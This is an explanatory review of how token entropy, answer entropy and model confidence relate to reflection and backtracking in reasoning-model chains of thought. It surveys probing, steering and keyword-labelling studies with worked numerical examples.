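# Confidence and entropy in chain-of-thought reasoning, and their relation to reflection and backtracking

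## What do entropy, confidence and backtracking mean in a reasoning trace?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, often at great length, before answering. The text between the question and the final answer is called the reasoning trace or, in many papers, the chain of thought. Traces often contain sentences such as "Wait, let me double-check", after which the model repeats a calculation, tries another method or drops an answer it had reached. Researchers want to know whether measurable uncertainty accompanies these sentences and, if so, what the uncertainty is about. Most of their evidence comes from open-weight models, because anyone can inspect the numbers inside them.

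### From a prefix to a long trace

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the text so far, the prefix, and computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores z into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while a temperature of 2 gives 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the prefix and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the trace is complete.

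Long traces with many checks are largely a product of training. In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can verify, and training raises the probability of the tokens in successful attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a well-known case, the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model made sixteen attempts at each question. Each attempt could earn one reward for a correct final answer and another for placing the working between special tags, and training compared its reward with the group's average. Neither reward depended on what the working contained. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The traces grew steadily longer, and at one stage the word "wait" suddenly became more common in reflective passages.

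Distillation is a cheaper method, in which developers train a smaller model on traces written by a stronger reasoning model. DeepSeek released several distilled models, and ones such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (a Llama model with 8 billion parameters) appear throughout the research. A "wait" in a distilled model's trace may be little more than a habit copied from the stronger model. The full DeepSeek-R1's phrasing is not purely a result of reinforcement learning either, because DeepSeek first trained it, unlike R1-Zero, on thousands of examples in a conversational style that the developers had chosen.

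### The parts of a trace

Suppose a gardener plants a tree every 5 metres along a 40-metre path, with one at each end, and the question is how many trees that takes. Here is an invented trace.

| Text | Kind of step |
|---|---|
| "The path is 40 metres and the spacing is 5 metres, so I divide 40 by 5." | Forward step |
| "So the answer is 8 trees." | Answer proposal |
| "Let me check: 8 times 5 is 40, so that works." | Check that confirms the answer |
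| "Wait, 8 is the number of gaps. With a tree at both ends there is one tree more." | Backtrack that changes the answer |
| "So the answer is 9 trees." | Answer proposal |

An answer proposal is a sentence that reaches a candidate answer and after which the model could stop. The term comes from *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Stephen Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, November 2026), which excludes hedged guesses ("Maybe the answer is 8") and sentences that only question an answer.

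Reflection is any step in which the model comments on or checks what it has already written, whether or not anything changes. Backtracking is a step in which the model turns back from a line of work or a proposed answer to revise or recheck it. The two overlap, and studies separate them differently. Some would count the multiplication in the third row as backtracking because it returns to a proposed answer, while others would count only the remark about gaps. The multiplication is correct, but it doesn't catch the wrong answer because it checks only the division, not whether the model read the question correctly.

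### Entropy of the next token and of the answer

Shannon entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, define token entropy as the entropy of the model's distribution over the next token at one position in the text:

H = −Σ p ln p

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and the natural logarithm gives entropy in nats. If one token at a position has probability 0.97 and three others have 0.01 each, the likely token contributes 0.97 × 0.030 ≈ 0.03 and each unlikely one contributes 0.01 × 4.6 ≈ 0.046, for a total of about 0.17 nats. If three candidates have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, they contribute 0.35, 0.36 and 0.32, for a total of about 1.03 nats. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of options, about 1.2 in the first case and 2.8 in the second.

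Entropy is a property of the position rather than the word sampled there, so the same "wait" may come from a nearly certain distribution in one place and a flat one in another. The model occasionally samples a token with a 1% probability even where entropy is very low. Entropy also depends on the sampling temperature, so values from studies that use different temperatures are not directly comparable. Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on AIME problems at temperature 1 and collected more than a million tokens. Entropy was below 0.01 nats at just over half of the positions and above 0.672 nats at a fifth of them.

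Wang and colleagues call high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" because they often mark places where the reasoning can branch. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) argues that entropy is also high where the candidates are near-synonyms, such as "company" and "company's", and the choice makes no difference to what follows. It proposes swapping the token, letting the model continue and checking whether the outcome changes. In the strict sense, a token is a forking token only if several continuations are plausible and the choice between them affects what follows.

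Answer entropy applies the same formula to the distribution over the model's final answers, instead of tokens, given the trace so far. Researchers can estimate it by resampling, which means cutting the trace at some point, having the model continue from there many times and counting the final answers. If 16 of 20 continuations end in "9" and 4 in "8", the answer entropy is about 0.50 nats. A quicker method, forced answering, is to cut the trace, add a phrase that makes the model answer immediately and read off the probabilities of the possible answers. The two methods can give different results because only resampling lets the model reason further before answering.

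Free-form answers need one more step, since "0.5" and "one half" are different strings with the same meaning. Semantic entropy handles this by grouping sampled answers by meaning before applying the formula. Its main drawback is the extra computation needed to generate several answers to each question. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses ten.

Token entropy can be high even when answer entropy is zero, for example when several wordings all lead to the same answer. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) attributes this to the fact that a single next-token distribution covers both the choice of connective and the choice of content.

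### Confidence: stated, computed and latent

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) uses "confidence" to mean a model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. The simplest way to obtain this estimate is to ask the model, and the number or phrase it gives in reply is called verbalized confidence. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) follows each answer with a message requesting only a probability between 0 and 1, which a script extracts from the response.

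To measure confidence in the middle of a trace, Stephen Cheng and colleagues stop the model after it proposes an answer, append an unfinished sentence about confidence "on a scale from 0 to 9", and look at the probabilities of the ten digits that could come next. If the model gives 7 a probability of 0.2, 8 a probability of 0.5 and 9 a probability of 0.3, the expected confidence is 8.1. This average captures finer differences than a single printed digit would. *ConfTuner* (2025) does much the same with the tokens for 0 to 100. Another variant, also in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation*, shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is correct, and compares the probabilities of "True" and "False".

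Confidence can also be computed from the probabilities the model gave the tokens in its answer. This needs no extra question, but a sequence's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks with length. Ten tokens at 0.95 each have a combined probability of about 0.60. Braun and colleagues point out that a sequence's probability also depends on wording, since many different sentences can express the same conclusion.

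These methods rest on a distinction that Kumaran and colleagues take from research on human and animal decisions. In a first-order account, confidence comes from the same signal that produced the decision. For a language model, that signal is the set of probabilities behind the answer's tokens. In a second-order account, a separate computation evaluates the answer after it is produced, using partly independent information. This second evaluation may catch errors that first-order confidence misses. In the tree example, the model may have written "8" with a probability near one, so first-order confidence would be high despite the error. An evaluation that checks 8 against the words "a tree at each end" could still give low confidence.

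Researchers use "first-order" and "second-order" slightly differently. Braun and colleagues call uncertainty first-order if it appears in the output probabilities and second-order if the model can put it into words. The two usages differ if a stated number only reports token probabilities. Under Kumaran and colleagues' definition, that number would be first-order confidence, however it was obtained, so asking the model does not by itself establish which kind one has measured.

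### Activations, probes and steering

Latent confidence is the confidence researchers estimate from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, rather than from its words or output probabilities. At each token position the model holds a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer adds to this vector rather than replacing it. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) writes such a residual connection as f(x) + x, where x is the input, which a shortcut carries forward unchanged, and f(x) is what the layer adds. In the models that *ReflCtrl* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines, every layer makes two additions, one from an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and one from a small feed-forward network. The running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this total into the logits for the next token.

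A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from these vectors. For example, a researcher might collect the activations at the end of a thousand traces, mark each trace as right or wrong, fit a logistic regression, and test it on questions that weren't used to fit it. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about correctness, but this doesn't show that the model uses it.

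A difference-in-means direction is even simpler. It is the average activation in one set of cases minus the average in a contrasting set. Stephen Cheng and colleagues take the average over 100 answer proposals with high verbalized confidence and subtract the average over 100 with low verbalized confidence. If each activation vector had only two numbers, a high-confidence average of (3, 1) and a low-confidence average of (1, 2) would give the direction (2, −1).

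Steering adds such a vector v to the activations h while the model is generating text:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α reverses it. With α = 0.5 and the toy direction above, an activation of (1, 1) becomes (2, 0.5). If the text then changes as expected, the direction has a causal effect, which is more than a probe can establish. But as Stephen Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, a model that responds to a push along a direction may not rely on that direction to the same extent when left alone. Strong steering can also damage the output. Yan and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they steered strongly at every token, so they intervene only at the start of each new step.

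### Measures of accuracy and effect

The studies report statistics such as AUROC, calibration and Cohen's d. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case (a correct answer, say) above a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that about 80% of the answers it rates at 80% are correct. A model can be perfectly calibrated and still have an AUROC of 0.5 if it assigns 70% to every answer and gets 70% of them right. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the groups' typical standard deviation. Unlike a significance test on tens of thousands of tokens, it shows how much the groups overlap. If both distributions are bell-shaped and equally wide, a d of 0.4 means that a random member of the higher group scores above a random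 member of the lower one about 61% of the time.

### How studies decide what counts as reflection

Traces are too long to label by hand in bulk, so to compare reflective steps with others, researchers usually split each trace at blank lines and search the paragraphs for words that suggest reflection. Yan and colleagues label a paragraph reflective if it contains "wait", "let me check", "double-check" or "alternatively".

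A sample trace in the paper shows how the keyword rule can mislabel steps. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is working out how many eggs a woman has left to sell, and one paragraph opens with "Wait, so she uses 3 eggs in the morning" before adding 3 and 4 for the first time. The rule counts this as reflection, although it is a new step in the calculation. Later the model rechecks its answer by setting up equations and deriving it again, but the rule does not count this as reflection because none of the keywords appears.

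Keyword lists also differ a great deal.

- *From Emergence to Control* (2025) includes "wait", which makes up about 97% of the reflections it detects in DeepSeek-R1's output.
- *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) leaves "wait" out because it produces too many false positives, and keeps to terms such as "recheck" and "reconsider".
- *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) lists "but" and "maybe" among the reflection keywords of Qwen3-4B-Thinking and GPT-OSS-20B.

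A trace that repeats "wait" but contains no other reflection keywords would count as highly reflective under the first list and not at all reflective under the second. Even a strict list can produce false positives. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* gives the example of a response that says to increase a number "and check again", which describes a search procedure rather than a second look at earlier reasoning.

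The alternative is to have another language model judge each step. Judges can recognise a check that contains no keyword, and they can make finer distinctions. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) uses a judge to distinguish between rechecks that confirm earlier work, rechecks that correct it, and broader rethinking. On 1,000 steps, the judge agreed with a human expert 88.7% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.81. Counting backtracks is harder, and *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of four approaches suggested in a row, which could count as four backtracks, one, or none. Its human annotators and its judge reached a kappa of 0.71 on the easier question of whether a trace contained any backtracking.

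Raw agreement makes these methods look more accurate than they are, because most steps are not reflective. Yan and colleagues compared their keywords with a judge, Qwen3-32B, on 28,413 steps from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and found 87.3% agreement. A rule that never labelled anything as reflective would have scored 82.7%. The judge accepted 64.8% of the steps the keywords flagged (the precision), and the keywords found 59.0% of the steps the judge marked (the recall). Their counts give a kappa of about 0.54. Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions, since the judge was to mark only the first step of a reflective passage, while the keywords flag any paragraph that contains them. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) reports over 85% agreement between keywords and several judges, a figure that calls for the same caution. That study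 also treats "alternatively" as a sign of backtracking rather than reflection.

How much labeling errors matter depends on how the labels are used. Averages tolerate them fairly well. When Yan and colleagues recomputed their reflection direction from the judge's labels, it pointed largely the same way as the original, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.81 (1 would be identical). But the errors can directly distort a count of how often a model reflects. They can also distort a comparison of entropy or confidence if the label lumps together checks that confirm an answer and backtracks that overturn it, since the model may be in quite different states in the two cases.

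Stephen Cheng and colleagues look only at what follows an answer proposal. A judge finds the proposals, with a precision of 0.91 on mathematics and 0.87 on multiple-choice questions against the team's own annotations. They then check whether the next token is one of seven words, among them "Wait", "But" and "Hmm". In three 32-billion-parameter models, one of these words followed 52% to 62% of the proposals after which the model kept reasoning, and no more than 2% of the final ones. Such a word is therefore strong evidence that the model will go on. Its absence is much weaker evidence that the model will stop, because the model also kept reasoning after many proposals without one (38% to 48% of those it continued from).

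## Does token entropy rise when a model reflects or backtracks?

Token entropy tends to be somewhat higher inside and just before reflective passages, but the difference is modest and some studies do not find it. The result depends heavily on where researchers measure entropy. In the example of the trees along a path, they could measure it at the word "Wait", or average it over the sentence about gaps, the check that comes just before, or the whole trace. Entropy may rise on one of these measures but not another, so two studies can disagree about whether it rises and both be right.

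### Which words have high entropy

Wang and colleagues averaged the entropy at the positions where each token appeared in their Qwen3-8B traces, and listed the 100 tokens with the highest averages among those that occurred more than 100 times. "Wait" is on the list, but so are "thus", "since", "because", "suppose" and "assume". The tokens with the lowest averages are mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions.

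Wang and colleagues also tested whether the high-entropy positions affect the model's scores. They ran the model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, using one sampling temperature where entropy exceeded 0.672 nats, their cut-off for the top fifth of tokens, and another everywhere else. Lowering the temperature at the high-entropy positions hurt scores far more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at those positions gave much better scores than raising it at the others, where a higher temperature could reduce the output to nonsense. The model evidently benefits from some variety at the high-entropy positions, which fits the idea that the reasoning forks there. But the experiment treated all these positions alike, and only some of them are related to reflection.

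Many of the other high-entropy words open a new step. On SVAMP, a set of elementary word problems, *Partial Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) found high average entropy at "For", "Since", "Given" and "First". Reasoning can continue in many ways after a step ends, so the next word is hard to predict whether or not it begins a check. "Wait" also usually opens a sentence, so its high average entropy may be due more to its position than to reflection. A fair test would compare entropy at the start of reflective steps with entropy at the start of other steps, which a list of words can't do.

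Two other studies counted words at high-entropy positions instead of averaging the entropy of each word. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. It marked the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy in each trace and kept only stretches in which at least three of five neighbouring tokens were marked. The twenty most frequent words in these stretches include "wait", "check", "hold", "maybe", "perhaps" and "seems". *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranked 45.9 million tokens from the 7B, 14B and 32B versions of the same distilled model by entropy. The lowest 60% contributed almost nothing to the total entropy, and the most frequent whole words in the top 20% were mainly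 transition words.

Such counts depend on how often a word appears as well as how often it has high entropy. Suppose a model writes "wait" 400 times and "unless" 10 times, and that 20 of the "wait"s and all 10 of the "unless"es are among the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy. "Wait" then ranks higher on the list, although only 5% of its occurrences have high entropy, the share expected by chance. Reasoning models write "wait" very often, so the word could appear on these lists even if it were no more likely than the average token to have high entropy. Guan and colleagues also treat a trace's average entropy as a rough count of its transition words. That would require most transition words to have high entropy, but their data show only that many high-entropy tokens are transition words.

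*Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025) links "So", "Hmm" and "Wait" to peaks in mutual information, which here measures how much the model's internal state at a position reveals about the correct answer. This literature sometimes presents the result as a similar finding, but the peaks are not evidence about token entropy, because a state can reveal a great deal about the answer whether or not the next word is certain.

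### At the first word of a reflection

The word that opens a reflection is often quite predictable. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) note in *ARES*, a study of models that reason about text and images, that "but" and "however" can have very low entropy even where they mark an important turn, though they give no figures for individual words. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports that a reasoning model gave "wait" an average probability of 0.88 across 492 instances, taken from the 100 responses in which it used the word most often.

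If a token has a probability of 0.88 and a single alternative takes the remaining 0.12, entropy is 0.37 nats. If ten alternatives share the remainder equally, entropy is 0.64 nats. Both values are below the cutoff for the top fifth of tokens by entropy in Wang and colleagues' data.

However, the way the study selected its instances probably raises the average. Responses with the most "wait"s are likely to be repetitive, and repetition makes a word easier to predict. The study also could only average over places where the word appeared. Suppose a model gives "wait" a probability of 0.9 at half of the possible positions and 0.1 at the other half. The word will appear nine times as often at the positions where it is likely, so its average probability where it appears will be 0.82, although the average over all positions is 0.5.

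Stephen Cheng and colleagues avoid this problem by looking at every answer proposal, whatever word comes next. At each one, they add up the probabilities of backtracking words such as "Wait", "But" and "Hmm". The totals cluster near 0 to 0.1 and 0.9 to 1, so at most proposals the model is close to certain either that a backtracking word will follow or that it will not.

Entropy need not be low there, however. If "Wait" has a probability of 0.5, "But" 0.3 and "Hmm" 0.2, the total is 1 but the entropy is 1.03 nats. The model would be certain to turn back, and the entropy would come only from the choice of first word. Cases like this may partly explain the high average entropy that Wang and colleagues found for "wait".

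Their result still conflicts somewhat with the figure of 0.88, since both concern the word "wait" itself. Both could be right if the entropy at "wait" varies widely between occurrences. If it were 0.1 nats at 70% of occurrences and 2.5 nats at the rest, the average would be 0.82 nats, well into the range of the top fifth, even though most occurrences were easy to predict. The models, problems and sampling methods may also differ. The evidence does rule out a simple rule that a model is uncertain about the next word whenever it writes "wait".

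### Inside the reflective sentence

A predictable first word can still open an uncertain sentence. For this reason Chen and colleagues average the entropy over a window of w consecutive tokens:

H̄ₜ = (Hₜ + Hₜ₊₁ + … + Hₜ₊w₋₁) / w

If "But" has an entropy of 0.05 nats and the next three tokens have 1.2, 0.9 and 0.8, the four-token average is 0.74 nats, so the passage stands out even though its first word does not. In the paper's tests, windows of four to eight tokens were better than single tokens at identifying what it calls reasoning-critical tokens. Single tokens were too sensitive to punctuation and function words, and windows of 16 to 32 tokens included too much predictable text. Reasoning-critical tokens are a wider category than reflection, though, and include words such as "assume" and "conclude".

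The most direct evidence about reflective sentences comes from *Reasoning with Exploration* (Daixuan Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The team split Qwen2.5-Base-7B's responses to mathematics problems into sentences, computed the average entropy of each, and searched for words such as "verify" and "check". Sentences containing these words had higher average entropy than the others. The paper plots the averages but gives no numbers, so the size of the difference is hard to compare with other studies. Qwen2.5-Base-7B is a base model that was not trained to produce long reasoning traces, but the team reports the same pattern for a distilled reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on programming problems.

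Part of the difference may come from the kind of text in reflective sentences. "Let's verify if this is correct" is ordinary prose, while many of the sentences it is compared with are mostly formulas, whose parts are among the most predictable tokens in a trace. A sentence without formulas will therefore tend to have higher average entropy whatever its purpose. Comparing reflective sentences with other prose sentences, such as ones that plan the next step, would show whether reflection itself is linked to higher entropy.

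*Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) reports a similar pattern with a related measure, the model's confidence in its tokens averaged over a sliding window. Sharp drops in this average can come with repeated phrases such as "wait", "however" and "think again". The observation is about the lowest-confidence stretches of a trace, so it doesn't establish how often confidence drops without these phrases, or how often the phrases appear without a drop.

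### In the text before a reflection

If uncertainty leads a model to reflect, entropy should be higher before the reflection starts. To test this, Yan and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B answer all 1,319 test questions in GSM8K. They split each trace into steps and sorted the steps by whether the next one was reflective. This gave 16,582 steps before a reflective step and 33,874 before a non-reflective one.

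| Entropy of the step | Before a reflective step | Before another step | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over its tokens | 0.734 | 0.599 | 0.38 |
| Highest single token | 2.401 | 2.028 | 0.50 |

With so many steps, these gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, but the two groups overlap heavily. If both measures are normally distributed, a random step from before a reflection would have higher average entropy than a random other step about 61% of the time, and higher maximum entropy about 64% of the time. Entropy alone is therefore not a reliable predictor of whether a given step will lead to a reflection. Maximum entropy also depends on length, because a longer step has more chances to include a very uncertain token. If the steps before reflections are longer than the others, that alone would widen the gap in maximum entropy.

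Errors in the keyword labels also affect the comparison. In Yan and colleagues' audit of their keywords, the judge rejected about a third of the flagged steps and marked 8.4% of the others as the start of a reflection. If these errors were unrelated to entropy, they would shrink the measured gap, and the observed difference of 0.135 would correspond to a true one of about 0.24. The errors are not random, however, because the keywords often flag a paragraph in the middle of a reflection. The step before it is then also reflective, so the comparison includes entropy inside reflections as well as before them. The audit's error rates may also not apply exactly to the entropy comparison, in which a third of the next steps count as reflective. The keywords flagged only 15.8% of steps in the audit, which used the same model and dataset.

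A keyword such as "Wait" is a more reliable sign of reflection when it opens a step. In *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026), two language models labelled steps from two small distilled models on competition mathematics, and they labelled more than 90% of the steps that opened with "Wait" as reflection. Even then, the label covers different behaviours. *Oops, Wait* (2026) divides "wait"s by whether they come before or after the point where the probability of the model's answer jumps. The earlier ones tend to extend or reconsider the reasoning, and the later ones tend to introduce a recheck. Entropy might rise before one kind and not the other, and an average over both would hide this.

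Stephen Cheng and colleagues made a narrower comparison and found no significant relationship. They took sentences that propose an answer and compared the entropy of those after which the model kept reasoning with the entropy of those after which it stopped, using three 32-billion-parameter models (Qwen 3, Olmo 3 Think and a distilled DeepSeek-R1) and five datasets. They report the result only in a footnote, without numbers, so they may have missed a small difference. But if they simply pooled the proposals, that would, if anything, have made a difference easier to find. Traces that consider three or more different answers contain 17 to 27 proposals on average, compared with 5 to 9 for traces with only one answer, so unsettled traces are over-represented among the proposals after which the model kept reasoning.

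These two results come closest to a real conflict in this area, because both teams measured entropy in the text before the model either looked back or did not. But Stephen Cheng and colleagues compared only sentences that propose an answer, which probably contain similar amounts of prose and mathematics. Yan and colleagues compared steps of every kind, including routine calculations that lead straight to the next calculation. Some of the entropy gap they found may therefore come from the kinds of steps that tend to precede a reflection, and not from greater uncertainty within any one kind. The outcomes also differ, since a model that keeps reasoning after a proposal doesn't always start with a backtracking word and may not check anything. Splitting the GSM8K steps into answer proposals and other steps would show whether the two findings really disagree.

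### Over the whole trace

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked at whether traces with higher average entropy are more likely to contain a change of strategy. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B by reinforcement learning on three kinds of task: cryptic crossword clues, mathematics problems, and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a grid to free a trapped car. They saved 20 versions of the model during each training run and tested each version at four temperatures, with eight traces per problem, which produced 723,200 traces.

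Their "reasoning shift" is much rarer than a reflection. The model has to abandon its strategy for a different one, so checking the arithmetic does not count. A filter first searched for verbal cues, and GPT-4o then judged whether the trace contained a shift. On MATH-500, GPT-4o's labels agreed well with the majority vote of human annotators (kappa = 0.79). A shift appeared in 7.6% of the traces.

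They then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the odds of a shift:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + βz

Here p is the probability that a trace contains a shift, and z is the trace's average entropy in standard deviations from the mean for its task. Each problem has its own constant a, so β reflects differences between traces of the same problem. The odds ratio, e^β, is the factor by which the odds of a shift change when entropy rises by one standard deviation. A ratio above 1 means that shifts are more common in high-entropy traces. The last column of the table applies each ratio to the overall rate of shifts, as a rough guide to the size of the effect.

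| Task | Traces with a shift | Odds ratio | Approximate rate with entropy one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswords | 1.2% | 2.05 | 2.5% |
| Rush Hour | 14.3% | 1.19 | 16.6% |
| Mathematics | 2.6% | 0.58 | 1.6% |

The odds ratio for all three tasks together was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 1.02), so the data are compatible with no overall relationship. This combined figure is not very informative, because the tasks show opposite relationships. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro suggest that high-entropy traces in mathematics may be rambling, with the model exploring in many directions without clearly changing its plan.

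The mathematics result appears to contradict what Yan and colleagues and Daixuan Cheng and colleagues found, also on mathematics, but it uses an average over the whole trace, which is a poor measure of entropy at any particular moment. If a sentence of 20 tokens has an entropy one nat above the rest of a 2,000-token trace, it raises the trace's average by only 0.01 nats. Entropy could therefore jump at every shift and the regression might not detect it. Entropy could also be high throughout a trace that contains no shifts.

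Whole-trace averages also depend on how much predictable text a trace contains. *U-Space* demonstrated this with Gemma 4, Google's open-weight model. The researchers let the model settle on an answer, padded the reasoning with text that should not affect its certainty, and confirmed that the answer stayed the same. The average entropy drifted towards that of the padding. If a trace has 500 tokens averaging 0.4 nats and the model adds 500 tokens of routine rechecking at 0.1 nats, the average falls to 0.25 nats, whether or not the model's certainty about the answer has changed. Long stretches of predictable text could likewise lower the average of a trace with a shift.

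Temperature may also account for part of the pattern. The regression pools traces from all four temperatures without controlling for temperature, which affects both how varied the text is and how often shifts occur. At 0.7, the highest setting, 2.4% of crossword traces contained a shift, twice the overall rate. In mathematics, the rate at 0.7 was 2.2%, slightly below the overall 2.6%. If traces at 0.7 have higher entropy, as one would expect, temperature alone would raise the odds ratio for crosswords and lower it for mathematics, which is the pattern in the table. Temperature can't explain the result for Rush Hour, where shifts were less common at 0.7 but the odds ratio was still above 1.

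### Hard questions and easy questions

Differences in question difficulty can also make entropy and reflection rise together. Hard questions lead to more reflection. On GSM8K, Yan and colleagues found that 25.8% of steps were reflective on questions the model usually answered correctly and 37.5% on questions it usually got wrong. In Stephen Cheng and colleagues' data, a backtracking word followed 38% to 41% of non-final answer proposals on GSM8K and 67% to 78% on the much harder AIME 2026. Hard questions probably raise entropy too. Chen and colleagues report more high-entropy tokens in answers to hard problems, although this is a count, not a proportion, and those answers are also longer. A study that pools easy and hard questions could therefore find a correlation even if entropy is unrelated to the moment at which the model reflects.

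Among these studies, only d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's regression fully controls for difficulty, by comparing traces of the same problem, but its entropy measurements are the least precise in time. Jiang and colleagues partly control for difficulty by setting their 5% threshold separately for each trace. A hard question therefore can't fill their word list just by raising entropy everywhere, though long traces still contribute more words. Yan and colleagues' entropy comparison and Daixuan Cheng and colleagues' sentence averages pool different questions without adjusting for difficulty.

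A rough calculation suggests that difficulty does not fully explain Yan and colleagues' result. Suppose half of all steps come from hard questions and half from easy ones, with reflection rates of 37.5% and 25.8%. Then 59% of the steps before a reflection and 46% of the other steps would come from hard questions. If entropy depended only on difficulty, steps from hard questions would need an average entropy about 1.0 higher than steps from easy questions to produce the observed gap of 0.135. That is implausible when the averages are only 0.6 to 0.7. The required difference would be even larger with fewer hard questions, which is more realistic for a model that gets 90% of GSM8K right.

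Questions within each of the two broad groups still differ from one another. An ambiguously worded question might raise both entropy and reflection even if the model usually gets it right, and a long calculation might lower both. Comparing steps within the same trace would remove these differences. Matching the steps by length and by type, such as calculation or answer proposal, would also help.

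## Is high token entropy doubt about the answer or only about the next word?

High token entropy means the next word is uncertain, but that uncertainty may not come from doubt about the answer. At a single point in a trace, either kind of uncertainty can be high while the other is low. Most studies have examined the link only indirectly, by comparing token entropy in correct and incorrect solutions, and their results conflict.

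### Two uncertainties at one position

Suppose a model has just written "So the answer is 107." It may now check the answer, restate it or wrap up, so the next word is "Wait" with probability 0.4, "So" with probability 0.3 or "Therefore" with probability 0.3. Token entropy is about 1.09 nats, well into the range of the top fifth of tokens in Wang and colleagues' data. But if 98% of the model's possible continuations end in 107 and the rest in one other number, answer entropy is only about 0.10 nats.

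Token entropy can also be low while the answer is still in doubt, for example in the middle of a formula. In the problem about trees along a path, suppose the model has written "40 ÷ 5 =" and its continuations are equally likely to give 8 or 9 as the final answer. The next symbol is still "8" with probability 0.99, because the division has only one result. The doubt is about how to read the question, which a later sentence will settle.

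| Position in the trace | Token entropy | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|
| After "So the answer is 107." | 1.09 nats | 0.10 nats |
| After "40 ÷ 5 =" | 0.06 nats | 0.69 nats |

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, write the first quantity as H(A | s) and the second as H(Y | s), where s is the text so far, A the next token and Y the answer. They define a token's information gain as the amount by which answer entropy falls once the token is in place. If Y is the answer that the model's own continuation would reach, a standard result in information theory limits this gain:

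expected fall in answer entropy ≤ the smaller of H(A | s) and H(Y | s)

After "So the answer is 107.", the next word can therefore reduce uncertainty about the answer by at most 0.10 nats on average. At least 0.99 of the 1.09 nats of uncertainty about the next word would remain even if we knew which answer the model was going to give. After "40 ÷ 5 =", the next symbol can remove at most 0.06 of the 0.69 nats of uncertainty about the answer. Token entropy thus limits how much the next token can reveal about the answer, but the token may reveal nothing about it.

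Sometimes the limit is reached. If the model has written "The question asks for the number of" and the next word is equally likely to be "gaps" or "trees", each leading to a different answer, then token entropy and answer entropy are both 0.69 nats, and the next word determines the answer. Distinguishing this position from the one after "107" requires measuring answer entropy, by resampling or forced answering. Both methods require running the model again at every position of interest, so many studies instead rely on whether the final answer was correct.

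### Reflections that confirm earlier work

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, studied a situation much like the one after "107". They call a check that only affirms what the model has already written a self-affirmation reflection. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solve 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then picked out the reflective steps and judged whether each affirmed the earlier work. Its accuracy was 80.6% on 20 problems the team had labelled by hand.

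The opening words of self-affirming reflections had lower average probabilities than those of other reflections. For a small sample, the team also had the model continue from each of the eight most likely opening words. In one example, the model had already given the right answer, and some continuations stopped while others checked once more. In an example of another kind of reflection, all the continuations checked.

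These figures are probabilities of the word the model wrote, not entropies, but a probability of 0.4 implies an entropy of at least 0.67 nats, the value when a single alternative takes the remaining 0.6. So the next word is uncertain where a self-affirming "Wait" has a probability of around 0.4. The uncertainty may be about whether to check a result that the model will keep in any case. The first word of a reflection may be easier to predict when the reflection has more to do, such as correcting an error, and "Wait" would then be most predictable where the answer is most in doubt.

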